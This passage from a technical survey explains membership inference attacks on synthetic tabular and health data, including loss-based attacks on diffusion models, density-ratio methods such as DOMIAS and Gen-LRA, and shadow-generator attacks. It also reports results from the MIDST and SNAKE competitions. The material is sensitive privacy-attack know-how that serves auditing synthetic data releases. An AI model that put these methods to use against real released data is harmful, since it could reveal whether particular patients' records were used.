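Chen and colleagues also attacked generators of health records, which are closer to the hospital's case. Each record described an intensive-care patient in 1,071 yes/no columns. Against WGAN-GP, a general-purpose GAN, the attacker reached an AUC of 0.89 from samples alone when the model was trained on 1,024 patients, and 0.56 when it was trained on 8,192. MedGAN, which was designed for health records, gave only 0.55 with 1,024 patients, so the choice of generator mattered about as much as the amount of data. The attacker drew 20,000 synthetic patients, about twenty for every real one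 in the smaller dataset. A hospital that trained on 1,000 patients and published 1,000 rows would give away less than in the test that reached 0.89.

### Generators that return a loss

GANs lack a per-record signal, as does any generator that the attacker sees only through its samples. But an attacker with a language model's weights can compute its loss on a target record written out as text. Diffusion models, which are now among the best generators of tables, also have a loss that anyone with the weights can compute.

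A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the developer mixes a real record x₀ with random noise ε,

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where α_t shrinks as the step t increases, so that later steps contain less of the record and more noise. The network sees x_t and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared distance between the prediction and ε, and training pushes it down for the training records. To test a target, the attacker chooses some noise and a step, mixes them with the target in the same way, and computes the loss. A low value suggests membership, much as it does for a classifier.

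Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the MIDST Challenge*, used this loss to win all four tracks of the competition that Shafieinejad and colleagues organised, which drew 71 participants and more than 700 entries. They first tried SecMI, a leading attack on image diffusion models, but it hardly beat guessing on tables. The plain loss did better, reaching an AUC of 0.67 with one fixed noise vector and a well-chosen step. At step 1,000, where almost nothing of the record remains, the AUC was 0.500. The result also depended heavily on the noise vector drawn. The best of 1,000 vectors gave 0.73, but a real attacker could not tell in advance which one that was.

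So for each record they computed the loss for 300 noise vectors at each of seven steps, 2,100 numbers in all, and trained a small neural network on the competition's practice models to turn these numbers into a membership score. This raised the AUC to 0.79. For the tracks without access to the weights, they trained a diffusion model on the synthetic table and computed the losses on that. Hayes and colleagues had used this approach eight years earlier with a copied GAN.

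The table sets the best scores for linked tables beside the single-table ones given earlier, again at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Access | Single table | Linked tables |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and synthetic data | 46% | 35% |
| Synthetic data only | 25% | 23% |

The best scores were lower in the tracks with linked tables, even though contestants had extra information about each transaction, such as the account behind it, which the organisers expected to help. Ward and colleagues point out that the winners ignored the extra tables. *MIA-EPT* (2025), an attack that also works without the model, came second among the linked-table entries that had only synthetic data, with 20%. It is unclear whether linked tables are safer or nobody has yet worked out how to use the links.

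The attacks can also succeed under a much stricter limit on false positives. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, reran the winning attacks on two diffusion models for tables, with and without access to the model weights, and identified more than 10% of members with no false positives. They tested 200 non-members per model, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the result does show that the attacks identify some records with confidence.

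### Attackers with less help

Besides having the practice models, contestants knew exactly how the organisers had trained the targets. Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues (2026), in *On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models*, removed these advantages step by step. They trained diffusion models on the same Czech bank transactions and on records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals, and measured success as the competition did.

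Most of the help was unnecessary. When it had the weights, the winning attack lost less than 3 percentage points by using one shadow model instead of many. Shadow models that were larger than the target, or that trained for longer, worked nearly as well as exact copies. Replacing half the columns of the attacker's reference data with random values did little harm to the version that used only synthetic data. But training the shadow models for much less time weakened the attack, and on the hospital data, shadow models smaller than the target made it collapse. A different attack, which compares synthetic rows with reference records, also did worse when its bank data came from a later period than the target's. An attacker outside the competition would still need similar records, but apparently not perfect ones or much computing power.

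The hospital controls two of the factors they varied, the size of the training set and the number of rows generated. Larger training sets greatly reduced the attack's success, while generating more rows increased it. When one of the models had trained on a small dataset, an attacker with ten times as many synthetic rows as real ones did far better, but the increase was much smaller for models trained on larger datasets. This is roughly what we would expect from the near-match example, since extra rows help the attacker most where each record has a noticeable effect. The Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production*, a white paper based on these experiments, advises organisations to collect more real data rather than generate large amounts of synthetic data from a little.

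These findings apply to models that add noise directly to the columns, such as TabDDPM. TabSyn, another diffusion model, first compresses each row into a short code and adds noise to the code. Most competition entries did not attack TabSyn, and the few that did scored lower on it than on TabDDPM. *FERMI* (2026) also found TabSyn considerably less exposed, and suggests that the compression smooths away details of individual rows. Shafieinejad and colleagues leave open whether the lower scores reflect real protection or a lack of attacks designed for such models. Zamanlooy and colleagues still describe strong attacks on these models as an open problem, so a low score against TabSyn is weak evidence that it is safe.

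### What comes from the generator and what from the release

Comparing the same kind of model under different levels of access helps separate the causes. An attacker who has a diffusion model's weights can use its loss, much as with a classifier. The fall from 46% to 25% in the competition is therefore mostly due to having only samples. The fall may overstate the effect of this restriction, since a better attack on samples could narrow the gap.

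GANs are harder to attack because the generator has no loss to compute for a given record. When Chen and colleagues attacked the general-purpose GAN trained on 8,192 patients, they reached an AUC of only 0.59 with the generator's weights and 0.56 with samples. With the discriminator, they reached 0.98. Training had left clear traces of nearly every member in the discriminator, which developers usually discard once training ends. A hospital that publishes a GAN should probably leave the discriminator out.

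Large training sets make both kinds of model harder to attack, but they do the same for classifiers. A classifier would also be harder to attack from samples alone. If the hospital published its classifier's predictions for 1,000 invented patients and offered no interface, an attacker interested in the 97-year-old would again have to infer whether she was in the training data from answers about other people. Attackers usually get synthetic data as a fixed set of samples, which is why generators look so much safer than classifiers in many comparisons. Part of that safety comes from the limited number of rows released, so the hospital would lose it by offering an interface that produces rows on demand, even if the model stayed the same.

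## Comparing synthetic and reference data around a record

The number of synthetic rows near a target is, by itself, little evidence that the target's record was in the training data. Routine patients have many neighbours in any file the hospital publishes, whether or not the generator was trained on their records. Several attacks correct for this by using auxiliary data as a reference sample. They look for places where the generator produces more rows than the reference sample would predict. Most of these attacks don't require the attacker to know what kind of generator the hospital used.

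Suppose the attacker has 1,000 synthetic rows and 1,000 reference records. A row or record counts as a neighbour if it has the target's diagnosis and a length of stay within five days of the target's. The attacker has two targets, one with a rare stay of 95 days and the other with a common stay of 6 days.

| Target | Synthetic neighbours | Reference neighbours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of 95 days | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
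| Stay of 6 days | 62 | 60 | 1.03 |

The generator produced four times as many rows around the first patient as expected from the population, and about the expected number around the second, routine patient. The first patient therefore seems more likely to be a member, even though the routine patient has more synthetic neighbours. Homer and colleagues compared each person's genotype with both the mixture and the general population for much the same reason.

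### A ratio of two densities

Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, turned this comparison into an attack called DOMIAS. The score for a record x is

score(x) = p_S(x) / p_R(x),

where p_S(x) is the density of synthetic rows at x, meaning how thickly they cluster there, and p_R(x) is the density of the real population. The attacker fits one density model to the synthetic file and another to the reference sample, divides the two estimates for each candidate, and answers "in" above some threshold. Any density model will do. The simplest is a kernel density estimator, which places a small bell curve on every record and averages the curves. Van Breugel and colleagues mostly used a neural network called BNAF.

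The ratio also does not depend on the scale used to record the data. In the example, the synthetic rows have a density of 0.8 per day around the long stay and 6.2 per day around the short one. If the attacker records the length of stay as a base-10 logarithm, the same rows have densities of about 175 and 60 per unit, because the interval from 90 to 100 days is very narrow on that scale. An attack that used the synthetic density alone would pick the routine patient when stays are measured in days and the unusual one when they are recorded as logarithms. Around each patient, the change of scale multiplies the reference density by the same factor as the synthetic density, so the ratios stay at 4 and 1.03. Van Breugel and colleagues prove that this holds for any reversible transformation, as long as the densities are exact.

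Most of the experiments used TVAE, a variational autoencoder for tables, trained on California housing data with eight numeric columns. When the training set had 500 records and the attacker had 10,000 synthetic rows, most of the improvement over earlier attacks came from using reference data, and less came from the neural density model. As the training set grew, the AUC of every attack fell towards 0.5.

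DOMIAS was also tested on synthetic versions of a private dataset of about 40,000 heart-failure patients. Half of the candidates were members. Among the 20% with the highest DOMIAS scores, 86% were members, compared with 75% for the best of the older attacks. DOMIAS did especially well on a minority of patients who took a particular type of blood pressure drug. Most of the older attacks missed this group's extra exposure because they look for dense regions and rarely flag records in sparse ones.

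### Counting among the nearest neighbours

*Data Plagiarism Index* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2024) replaces the density models with a count. The attacker pools the synthetic and reference records, finds the k records nearest to the target, and divides the number of synthetic ones by the number of reference ones. If the ten records nearest to the long-stay patient are eight synthetic and two reference, the index is 8/2, or 4. The ten nearest to the routine patient would split about evenly, for an index near 1. The attacker fixes k instead of choosing a radius, so the neighbourhood is wider where records are sparse and narrower where they are crowded.

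The attack is fast, but it was weak in its first test. Ward and colleagues ran it on eight generators trained on Adult, a standard set of US census records, and got AUCs from 0.501 to 0.532. A distance attack that also used reference data reached 0.623 on one of the generators, a Bayesian network. The two attacks' scores were only loosely correlated, so they were probably detecting different signs of membership.

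Ward and colleagues also looked at the 1% of training records with the highest index under the diffusion model TabDDPM. Nearly all described married, white, middle-aged people with high capital gains and incomes above $50,000. This suggests that TabDDPM produces too many rows of that kind. The pattern is weaker evidence about any one person's membership, because the attack's AUC on TabDDPM was 0.510 and similar people outside the training data probably scored almost as high.

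### Adding the target to the reference sample

A high DOMIAS score means that synthetic rows are unusually dense around the target. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* that this tests the wrong hypothesis, because the attacker wants to know whether the target's own record influenced those rows. Their attack, Gen-LRA, has four steps.

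1. The attacker fits a kernel density estimator to the m reference records.
2. The attacker adds the target to the reference records and fits the estimator again.
3. The attacker finds the k synthetic rows nearest to the target, with k = 10 by default.
4. For each of these rows s, the attacker takes the logarithm of the second density divided by the first. The sum is the score.

Adding the target changes the estimated density at s to

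p_new(s) = (m × p_R(s) + K(s − x)) / (m + 1),

where K(s − x) is the height at s of the bell curve centred on the target. Suppose there are 1,000 reference records and the target's curve has a height of 0.05 at a nearby synthetic row. If the reference density there is 0.002, adding the target raises it by 2.4%, and the row contributes about 0.024 to the score. If the reference density is 0.06, the target lowers it very slightly, and the row contributes −0.0002. The score is therefore high when several synthetic rows lie close to the target in a region where real records are rare.

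Ward and colleagues show that this is approximately a sum of density ratios at the synthetic rows around the target instead of at the target itself. So Gen-LRA differs less from DOMIAS than the objection suggests. Neither attack reruns the generator, so neither can separate the target's influence from that of a similar patient in the training data.

Using several rows seems to help when the generator makes imprecise copies. In a simulation, Ward and colleagues drew 500 training records with 40 numeric columns and made 500 synthetic rows, half of them fresh draws from the population and half noisy copies of training records. With little noise, DOMIAS, the distance to the nearest synthetic row and Gen-LRA with k = 1 performed about equally well, with an AUC of 0.69 and 40% of members found without a false positive. With moderate noise, DOMIAS and the nearest-row distance lost most of their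 power, while Gen-LRA with k = 10 kept much more. When the noise exceeded about 1.5 times the natural spread of each column, no attack did better than guessing. The simulated generator copies all its training records equally, whereas real generators tend to copy unusual records more.

### Predicting one column from the others

*MIA-EPT* tests for membership using the relationships between columns. For each column of the synthetic table, the attacker trains a model to predict it from all the others. The attacker then uses these models to predict each of the target's values from the rest, such as her length of stay from her age, diagnosis and other values. The idea is that the predictions will be more accurate for a record that the generator trained on, because the synthetic table preserves more of its particular combination of values.

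Some records are easy to predict even if they were not in the training data, so the attacker uses shadow generators, much as Shokri and colleagues used shadow models, to train an attack model that recognises the errors of members. Unlike with DOMIAS or Gen-LRA, the attacker needs auxiliary data and has to know the type of generator. In the best configurations, the attack model also took the record's actual values as input. This probably lets it judge whether an error is small for that kind of record, and DOMIAS uses the reference density for the same purpose.

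In tests on models from the MIDST competition, at a false positive rate of 10%, the attack found 22% of members for ClavaDDPM, which generates linked tables, 20% for TabDDPM and 15% for TabSyn. The adapted attack of Wu and colleagues found 25% for TabDDPM, but it requires training a new diffusion model on each synthetic table, while the column models take little compute.

### Which attack works best

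Ward and several co-authors have compared these attacks in three large benchmarks, using datasets from the public repository OpenML. The benchmarks appear in the Gen-LRA paper; *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduces software for running 13 attacks; and *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In all three, the researchers trained each generator on 80% of a dataset and used 10% as non-members and 10% as reference data. The attacker did not know the generator.

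| Benchmark | Datasets | Generators | Attacks | Attack that most often had the highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth-MIA | 48 | 9 | 13 | Gen-LRA, in 25% of runs |
| Ensemble study | 57 | 9 | 8 | Data Plagiarism Index, in 16% of runs |
| Gen-LRA study | 35 | 9 | 9 | Gen-LRA, in 39% of runs |

No attack was best everywhere, and the ranking changed between benchmarks. In the ensemble study, Gen-LRA came fifth of the eight attacks by average rank, although the generators were mostly the same as in the other two benchmarks. The ranking also depended on the measure. In Synth-MIA, the Data Plagiarism Index had the best average rank on AUC but the worst when the attacker could make no false accusations. With k = 10, the index can take only eleven values, so many records tie for the highest score, which may partly explain the difference.

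An attacker who doesn't know which generator was used can combine several attacks. In the ensemble study, Ward and colleagues combined all eight attacks by averaging their scores or by voting. The combinations had better average ranks than any single attack, although on any given dataset some single attack usually did better. A randomly chosen combination had a higher AUC than a randomly chosen single attack on 91% of synthetic datasets. Some attacks that did poorly alone contributed a lot to the combination because they made different mistakes from the others.

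A hospital can test its own release by running every attack and reporting the strongest result, as Ward and colleagues recommend in Synth-MIA. Averaged over all datasets, the strongest AUC ranged from 0.536 for PATEGAN, a generator trained with differential privacy, to 0.594 for RealTabFormer, which generates tables with the kind of network used for language models. The strongest attack identified between 2.6% and 5.3% of members without any false positives.

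Some of this is probably due to chance. A dataset of 1,000 records leaves only 100 non-members for the test. On average, an attack that guesses at random would score about 1% of members above all 100 non-members, and the best of ten independent guessing attacks would score about 3% above them. On small datasets, the lower figures are therefore about what we would expect from a generator that leaks nothing. The higher figure for RealTabFormer is harder to attribute to chance, since the model is known to produce near-exact copies of training records.

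The same doubt applies to a more surprising result. On the ten datasets where the attacks did best, they identified 19% of members with no false positives, even though PATEGAN was set to ε = 1. A correct implementation of differential privacy would prevent this, apart from errors in measuring the false positive rate. Either the implementation was faulty or chance played a large part, and picking the ten datasets after seeing the results makes chance a more likely explanation.

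### Synthetic hospital time series

*Synth-MIA* also found that smaller training sets leak more, but training set size accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the strongest AUC (correlation −0.24). *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data* (2026) found a clearer pattern in hospital data. It tested four generators of patient time series, Diffusion-TS, KoVAE, HALO and GHOSTS, at different training set sizes. In one set of tests, the attackers worked from the time series alone. In another, which covered only HALO and GHOSTS, they worked from fixed patient attributes alone. Some attacks also used auxiliary real records.

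With more than 500 training samples, no attack did better than chance in either setting. To check that the attacks were set up properly, the researchers ran sanity checks on the time series, in which every attack could identify actual training data with high probability. They also found that eICU, a separate database of intensive-care records, worked well as auxiliary data, so the attacks did not fail because they lacked a usable reference.

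This is good evidence that such generators don't leak much about the typical patient to these attackers. But 500 isn't a safe number in general. The models in the MIDST competition had far larger training sets and still leaked to attackers who didn't have the weights, though those attackers had practice models to learn from. A few people can also be exposed even when the overall score is near chance, as van Breugel and colleagues warn.

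### Choosing the reference data

The ratio is least reliable for rare records, where it is also most revealing. If synthetic and reference records were equally common around the long-stay patient, at least eight of the ten neighbours would still be synthetic about 5% of the time. An attacker who tested 1,000 such people, none of them members, would wrongly flag about 55. More rows help, since a split of 80 to 20 would almost never happen by chance. In the experiments of van Breugel and colleagues, small errors in the reference density led to large errors in the score, and simple density models did better than neural ones when reference data was scarce.

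A larger reference sample doesn't help if it comes from the wrong population. An insurer might use its own customers' records to attack a hospital's synthetic data. If long stays are common in the hospital but rare among the customers, every long-stay patient will get a high ratio, whether or not the hospital trained on their record. Van Breugel and colleagues tested this with synthetic data about diabetes patients and reference data in which up to 80% of people did not have diabetes. The attack performed worse as the mismatch grew, but with a small mismatch it performed only slightly worse and still beat the same attack without reference data.

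Even crude background knowledge can help an attacker. In another test on the housing data, the attacker had no reference records and knew only the average and standard deviation of one column, median income. The attack still worked better than one using the synthetic data alone. A hospital that wants to know its worst case should therefore test with its own holdout data, which matches the training population better than anything an outsider is likely to have.

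### Many columns and mixed types

Density is hard to estimate in a table with many columns, because few records have close neighbours. The Adult data has 109 columns once each category becomes its own yes/no column. Ward and colleagues found that DOMIAS did no better than guessing on it, because neither of its density models converged. The largest table in the original DOMIAS experiments had 35 columns.

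A more powerful density model does not always improve the attack. When Ward and colleagues replaced the kernel estimator in Gen-LRA with BNAF, a neural density model, the highest AUC fell from above 0.65 to about 0.56. Gen-LRA depends on the small change that adding one record makes to the density estimate, and two training runs of a neural network differ at random by more than that. Ward and colleagues expect the kernel estimator to fail on tables with far more than 100 columns.

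An attacker can also estimate the DOMIAS ratio without modelling densities, by training a classifier to tell synthetic rows from reference records and using the odds it gives for "synthetic". In the Gen-LRA study, this attack had the highest AUC in 16% of runs, more than any other attack except Gen-LRA.

Every neighbour count and kernel estimate needs a measure of distance, which is hard to define across columns of different types. The attacker has to decide, for example, how many days in hospital are equivalent to a different diagnosis. Giving each diagnosis its own yes/no column adds many columns, while numbering the diagnoses places number 3 closer to number 4 than to number 40 for no medical reason. Ward and colleagues nevertheless found that numbering worked best for Gen-LRA. The proof that units don't matter applies to exact densities. When densities are estimated, the attacker's choice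 of encoding can change who looks like a member. *MIA-EPT* largely avoids the problem because each of its column models predicts either a number or a category.

Knowing the generator can also reduce the problem. *TAMIS* (2025) describes an attack called MAMA-MIA, which still compares synthetic and auxiliary data but replaces the general density models with the statistics that the generator probably computed from its training records. The attacker has to know the generator and all its settings.

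## Shadow generators trained for a single target record

An attacker who knows which kind of generator the hospital used can train it many times, with and without the 97-year-old's record, and learn how the resulting files differ. Stadler and colleagues extended shadow models from classifiers to synthetic tables in this way. DOMIAS and Gen-LRA do not rerun the generator.

1. The attacker draws 1,000 records from the reference data, trains a generator on them and samples several synthetic datasets of 1,000 rows, which get the label "out".
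2. The attacker adds the target to the same 1,000 records, trains again, and labels the new synthetic datasets "in".
3. The attacker repeats this with other draws from the reference data.
4. The attacker reduces every synthetic dataset to a list of numbers, called features.
5. The attacker trains a classifier to tell "in" lists from "out" lists, and applies it to the hospital's file.

Each training example for this classifier is a whole dataset. A table of 1,000 rows and 18 columns holds 18,000 values, too many for a classifier trained on a modest number of examples, so the attacker has to summarise each table as a smaller set of features. A feature is useful if the target's record shifts it noticeably and the generator preserves that shift in the synthetic data.

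Stadler and colleagues tried three sets of features. The summary set contains the mean, median and variance of each numeric column, and the number of categories and the most and least frequent category of each categorical column. The histogram set contains the number of rows in each category or interval. The correlation set contains the correlation between every pair of columns. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, worked best of the classifiers they tried.

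### Ten targets in two datasets

They ran the membership game on the Adult census data and on discharge records from Texas hospitals. The real and synthetic datasets had 1,000 records each. The attacker had 10,000 reference records and trained ten shadow models. In each dataset they attacked five random people and five outliers, whom they picked by hand for having a rare categorical value or an extreme numerical one. The Texas outliers included patients with very high hospital charges or unusually severe illness.

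They reported the results as a privacy gain, which is the attacker's advantage with the real data minus the advantage with the synthetic data. The advantage with the real data is always 1, so

privacy gain = 1 − advantage with the synthetic data.

A gain of 1 means the attacker can only guess, and a gain of 0 means the synthetic data protects the target no better than the real data would.

The gain was close to 1 for the random targets but much lower for the outliers. With the summary features, four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8 under all three generators tested. Under CTGAN, a GAN designed for tables, three of the five had a gain below 0.3, and one had a gain below 0.005, which means the attacker was right about that patient almost every time.

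The hospital could not easily have predicted who would be exposed. The simplest generator draws each column independently. On the Adult data, every target had a gain of at least 0.64 when the attacker used the summary features. When the attacker used correlations, the lowest gain fell below 0.32, and a different person was the most exposed. This is odd because the generator does not model correlations. The reason may be that a rare category appears in the synthetic data only if somebody in the training data has it, and its appearance also changes the correlation table.

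Stadler and colleagues also compared synthetic data with an older method, based on an NHS England procedure, that deletes rows with rare categories, caps extreme numbers and groups similar values. It protected two of the Texas outliers well, probably because it deleted their rows, but the other three had a gain of 0.3 or less under at least one attack. A Bayesian network raised the gain for those three to at least 0.48, but lowered it from 1.0 to 0.62 for one patient whom the older method had protected. The synthetic data was also somewhat less useful. Classifiers that predicted a patient's risk of dying, on a five-level scale, were right 72.2% of the time after training on real data, 70.5% on the NHS-style data and 68.0% on the Bayesian network's output.

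Ten targets per dataset is a small sample, and an attack with ten shadow models is weak by later standards. The random targets were almost perfectly protected against this attack, but a stronger one might succeed on them.

### Ranges read from the data

Stadler and colleagues next attacked two differentially private generators, PATEGAN and PrivBayes (a Bayesian network trained with added noise). They set ε to 0.1, which by the bound they used should keep the attacker's advantage below about 0.11 and the privacy gain above 0.89, but two of the five Texas outliers had a gain below 0.1.

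The algorithms' privacy guarantee was valid, but the available code broke it. Both generators need to know the range of each numeric column and the possible categories of the others. The code read these from the training data without adding noise, so that users wouldn't have to supply them. If the longest stay in a hospital's data is 40 days without a certain patient and 95 days with her, the generator can produce stays longer than 40 days only if she is in the data. A single synthetic stay of 80 days then reveals that she is, however much noise the rest of the training adds.

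Stadler and colleagues changed the code so that the user supplies the ranges and categories separately. For the Texas data, they took the categories from the public documentation and the ranges from another year's records. Most outliers then had the protection the guarantee promises. A few still had less, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

Using independent ranges made the synthetic data much less accurate. Average accommodation charges were about 10,000 dollars in the real data. In the output of PrivBayes at ε = 10, the average was off by about 621,000 dollars with independent ranges and by 34,000 with ranges read from the data. The Bayesian network without differential privacy showed the same pattern (errors of 215,000 and 9,000 dollars), so ranges that are too wide, rather than the noise, cause much of the error. A hospital with unusual patients may have no independent source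 for better ranges.

### Counting the rows that match the target

Stadler and colleagues used the same features for every target. Houssiau and colleagues built features around the target in TAPAS, their software for testing synthetic data. Each feature is a counting query that gives the share of synthetic rows matching the target on every column in a random subset.

Suppose the target is a woman over 95 with a rare diagnosis, and the generator exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, apart from random variation in the 1,000 rows it draws. The expected counts might look like this.

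| Columns that must match | Expected count, target out | Expected count, target in | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 520 | 520.5 | 16 |
| Age band | 12 | 13 | 3.5 |
| Age band and diagnosis | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Her record adds at most about one to each count. That is negligible among 520 women, but it doubles the expected number of rows with her age band and diagnosis. Narrow queries are the most informative, provided that the generator preserves the combination. If it draws each column independently, and three other patients have her diagnosis, it produces on average about 0.04 matching rows without her record and 0.05 with it, which gives the attacker almost no information. The classifier learns from the shadow datasets which queries are informative for a given generator, so the attacker does not have to work this out in advance.

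Houssiau and colleagues tested the queries on MST, a differentially private generator that measures how often pairs of values occur together. The attacker knew 499 of the 500 training records and had to say whether the last one belonged to the target or to a particular other person. After training on 1,000 synthetic datasets, the attack reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for an attack using the features of Stadler and colleagues.

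They also used the attack to estimate the ε an attacker would face in practice. They chose the best attack and threshold on a tenth of their 2,500 test datasets and measured the error rates on the rest, which gave an interval from 0.86 to 1.39, compared with the generator's stated ε of 10. They suggest the gap may arise because the mathematical analysis of MST is too pessimistic, a randomly chosen dataset is easier to protect than the worst possible one, or a better attack exists. The experiment does not show which of these explains the gap, so a hospital could not safely treat 1.39 as the true value.

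### Finding the most exposed records

Because each target needs its own attack, the choice of targets matters a lot. Stadler and colleagues picked outliers by a rare value in one column, and Houssiau and colleagues picked a record whose combination of values would be unlikely if the columns were independent. Both rules could miss a 25-year-old man with a hip replacement, because neither his age nor the operation is rare on its own.

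Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, proposed a vulnerability score based on whole records. A record's score is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the real data,

V(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k,

with k = 5. When all the columns are categories, the distance between two records is simply the share of columns on which they differ. If a patient's five nearest neighbours differ from her in 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 of 17 columns, her score is 3.2/17, or 0.19. A routine patient with three exact duplicates and two neighbours that differ in one column has a score of 0.02. Numeric columns enter through a measure of similarity between their scaled values.

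Meeus and colleagues tested the score on the Adult data and a sample of the UK census. They generated synthetic data with Synthpop, which predicts each column from the previous ones using decision trees, and BayNet, a Bayesian network. For each method of choosing targets, they attacked ten records with counting queries. The table gives the average AUC.

| Method of choosing targets | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
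|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rare value in one column | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Unlikely combination, columns independent | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Vulnerability score | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On the census data, BayNet looks nearly safe when the auditor attacks random people but unsafe when the auditor chooses targets by vulnerability score. The top row also shows that random targets were not fully protected, and were least protected under Synthpop, which qualifies the earlier result of Stadler and colleagues. Meeus and colleagues trained 4,000 shadow generators per target instead of ten.

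The score takes almost no compute because it doesn't require a generator. Varying k from 1 to 50 made little difference. Differential privacy protected even the records with the highest scores. Against PrivBayes, the attack failed at ε = 1, still found some exposed records at ε = 10, and worked well at ε = 100.

### Attacks without real reference data

All of these attackers hold thousands of real records from the hospital's population, which may be hard to get. Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) replaced the real records with synthetic ones in *Synthetic is all you need*. Their weakest attacker has only the target's record, the released file and knowledge of the type of generator. This attacker trains a new generator on the released file, samples records from it, and builds shadow datasets from those records. A stronger attacker can draw as many rows as needed from the hospital's own generator.

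They attacked the ten records with the highest vulnerability scores in each of the same two datasets, again using Synthpop and BayNet as the generators. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the attacker uses to build shadow datasets | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Real reference records | 77.1% |
| Rows drawn from the hospital's generator | 65.5% |
| The released file only | 62.8% |

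With only the released file, the attack was much weaker but still worked. Its accuracy stayed about the same between 5,000 and 100,000 rows drawn from the generator.

Guépin and colleagues attribute part of the loss to what they call double counting. If the hospital trained on the target's record, the synthetic data already carries a trace of it. The attacker's "out" datasets then contain one trace of the record, and the "in" datasets contain two. The classifier therefore learns to distinguish one trace from two, although its task is to distinguish none from one.

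To see how much this matters, Guépin and colleagues gave the attacker rows from a generator that had never trained on the target. Accuracy rose to 85.8%, higher than with real reference records, perhaps because these rows resembled the hospital's 1,000 patients more closely than an outside sample would. A real attacker could not obtain such rows, because the hospital publishes data from only one generator. Deleting the synthetic rows closest to the target might produce similar data, but Guépin and colleagues did not test this and warn that it could bias the shadow datasets.

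### Attacks fitted to the generator's statistics

Some generators work only from marginals, which are tables of how often each combination of values occurs in a few columns. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAMA-MIA, which attacks such generators without training a classifier.

The generator chooses its marginals partly at random, to satisfy differential privacy. The attacker therefore runs the choosing step 50 times on samples of reference data and counts how often each marginal comes up. These runs stop before the generator produces any synthetic rows. The score for a target x is

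score(x) = Σ w_F × p_S(x_F) / p_R(x_F),

where the sum runs over the marginals F, w_F is the number of runs that chose F, and the two p's are the shares of synthetic and reference rows that match the target on the columns of F. Suppose 48 runs chose the pair age and diagnosis, and the target's combination occurs in 0.4% of synthetic rows and 0.2% of reference rows. The pair adds 48 × 2 = 96 to the score. A pair that only two runs chose would add about 2 if the shares were equal.

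Golob and colleagues compared MAMA-MIA with the TAPAS attack on three differentially private generators at ε = 10, each trained on 1,000 records of US demographic data. TAPAS used 4,000 shadow datasets. The times are processor times for attacking 32 targets.

| Generator | AUC, TAPAS | AUC, MAMA-MIA | Time, TAPAS | Time, MAMA-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.8 days | 14 minutes |
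| PrivBayes | 0.57 | 0.58 | 6.4 hours | 11 seconds |
| Private-GSD | 0.50 | 0.61 | 8.9 days | 6 minutes |

The differences in AUC for MST and PrivBayes are too small to mean much, because results varied by about 0.1 between trials, but the difference in time is very large. Private-GSD evolves a synthetic table step by step until it fits the marginals, and each run is so slow that repeating it thousands of times takes a great deal of computation.

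DOMIAS did no better than guessing in the main comparison, which suggests that knowing the generator helps a lot on data of this kind. On the California housing data, however, TAPAS did unexpectedly badly, and DOMIAS with a neural density model did somewhat better than guessing. Golob and colleagues think the data had too few columns for TAPAS, since nine columns allow only 84 three-column queries, while fifteen allow 455.

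MAMA-MIA also won SNAKE, a 2023 competition to tell whether households of at least five people were in the training data. At ε = 10, it scored 0.79 against MST and 0.71 against PrivBayes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The runners-up scored 0.60 and 0.62. Households are easier to detect than individuals, just as sets of 100 records were easier for the regulator to detect. The formal guarantee is also weaker for households, since the privacy loss for a household of five can be five times the stated ε.

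*TAMIS* removes most of the 50 simulated runs by inferring the generator's choice of marginals from the synthetic data. Simulations on reference data show which marginals the generator usually chooses, but strong privacy noise may make the actual choice unusual, and the released data reflects the actual choice. For MST, the attacker measures how strongly each pair of columns is related in the synthetic data and connects the columns into the tree with the strongest links. MST chooses its marginals the same way, but with added noise. The attacker's calculation takes less computing than one simulated run and doesn't require the generator's settings. On copies of the SNAKE task, the attack did as well as MAMA-MIA or better.

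### What the cost consists of

Fitted attacks need little compute but work only on generators whose statistics the attacker can identify. For most others, including GANs, the general attack with shadow generators remains the standard test for exposed individuals, and it needs a lot of compute and data. Meeus and colleagues trained 4,000 shadow generators and 200 test generators for each target, which took between 1.5 and 6 hours. Testing all 1,000 people in one small dataset would have taken up to 250 days. They also set aside 50,000 census records for the shadow datasets and 25,000 for the test datasets, a total of 75,000 records to audit a generator trained on 1,000. Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026), in *ReMIA*, cite this figure when they call such attacks impractical as a routine test. All three work for Aindo, which has its own synthetic data generator, but other researchers report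 similar numbers. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Averages*, used 1,000 shadow models per target and about 80,000 census records.

Evaluating an attack takes even more computation when the attacker has no reference data. With reference data, *Synthetic is all you need* trains 2,000 shadow generators and 100 test generators for each target record. Without it, the shadow datasets come from the release under attack, so each of the 100 test releases needs its own 2,000 shadow generators, for a total of 200,000. A real attacker has only one release to attack and so needs only 2,000 shadow generators.

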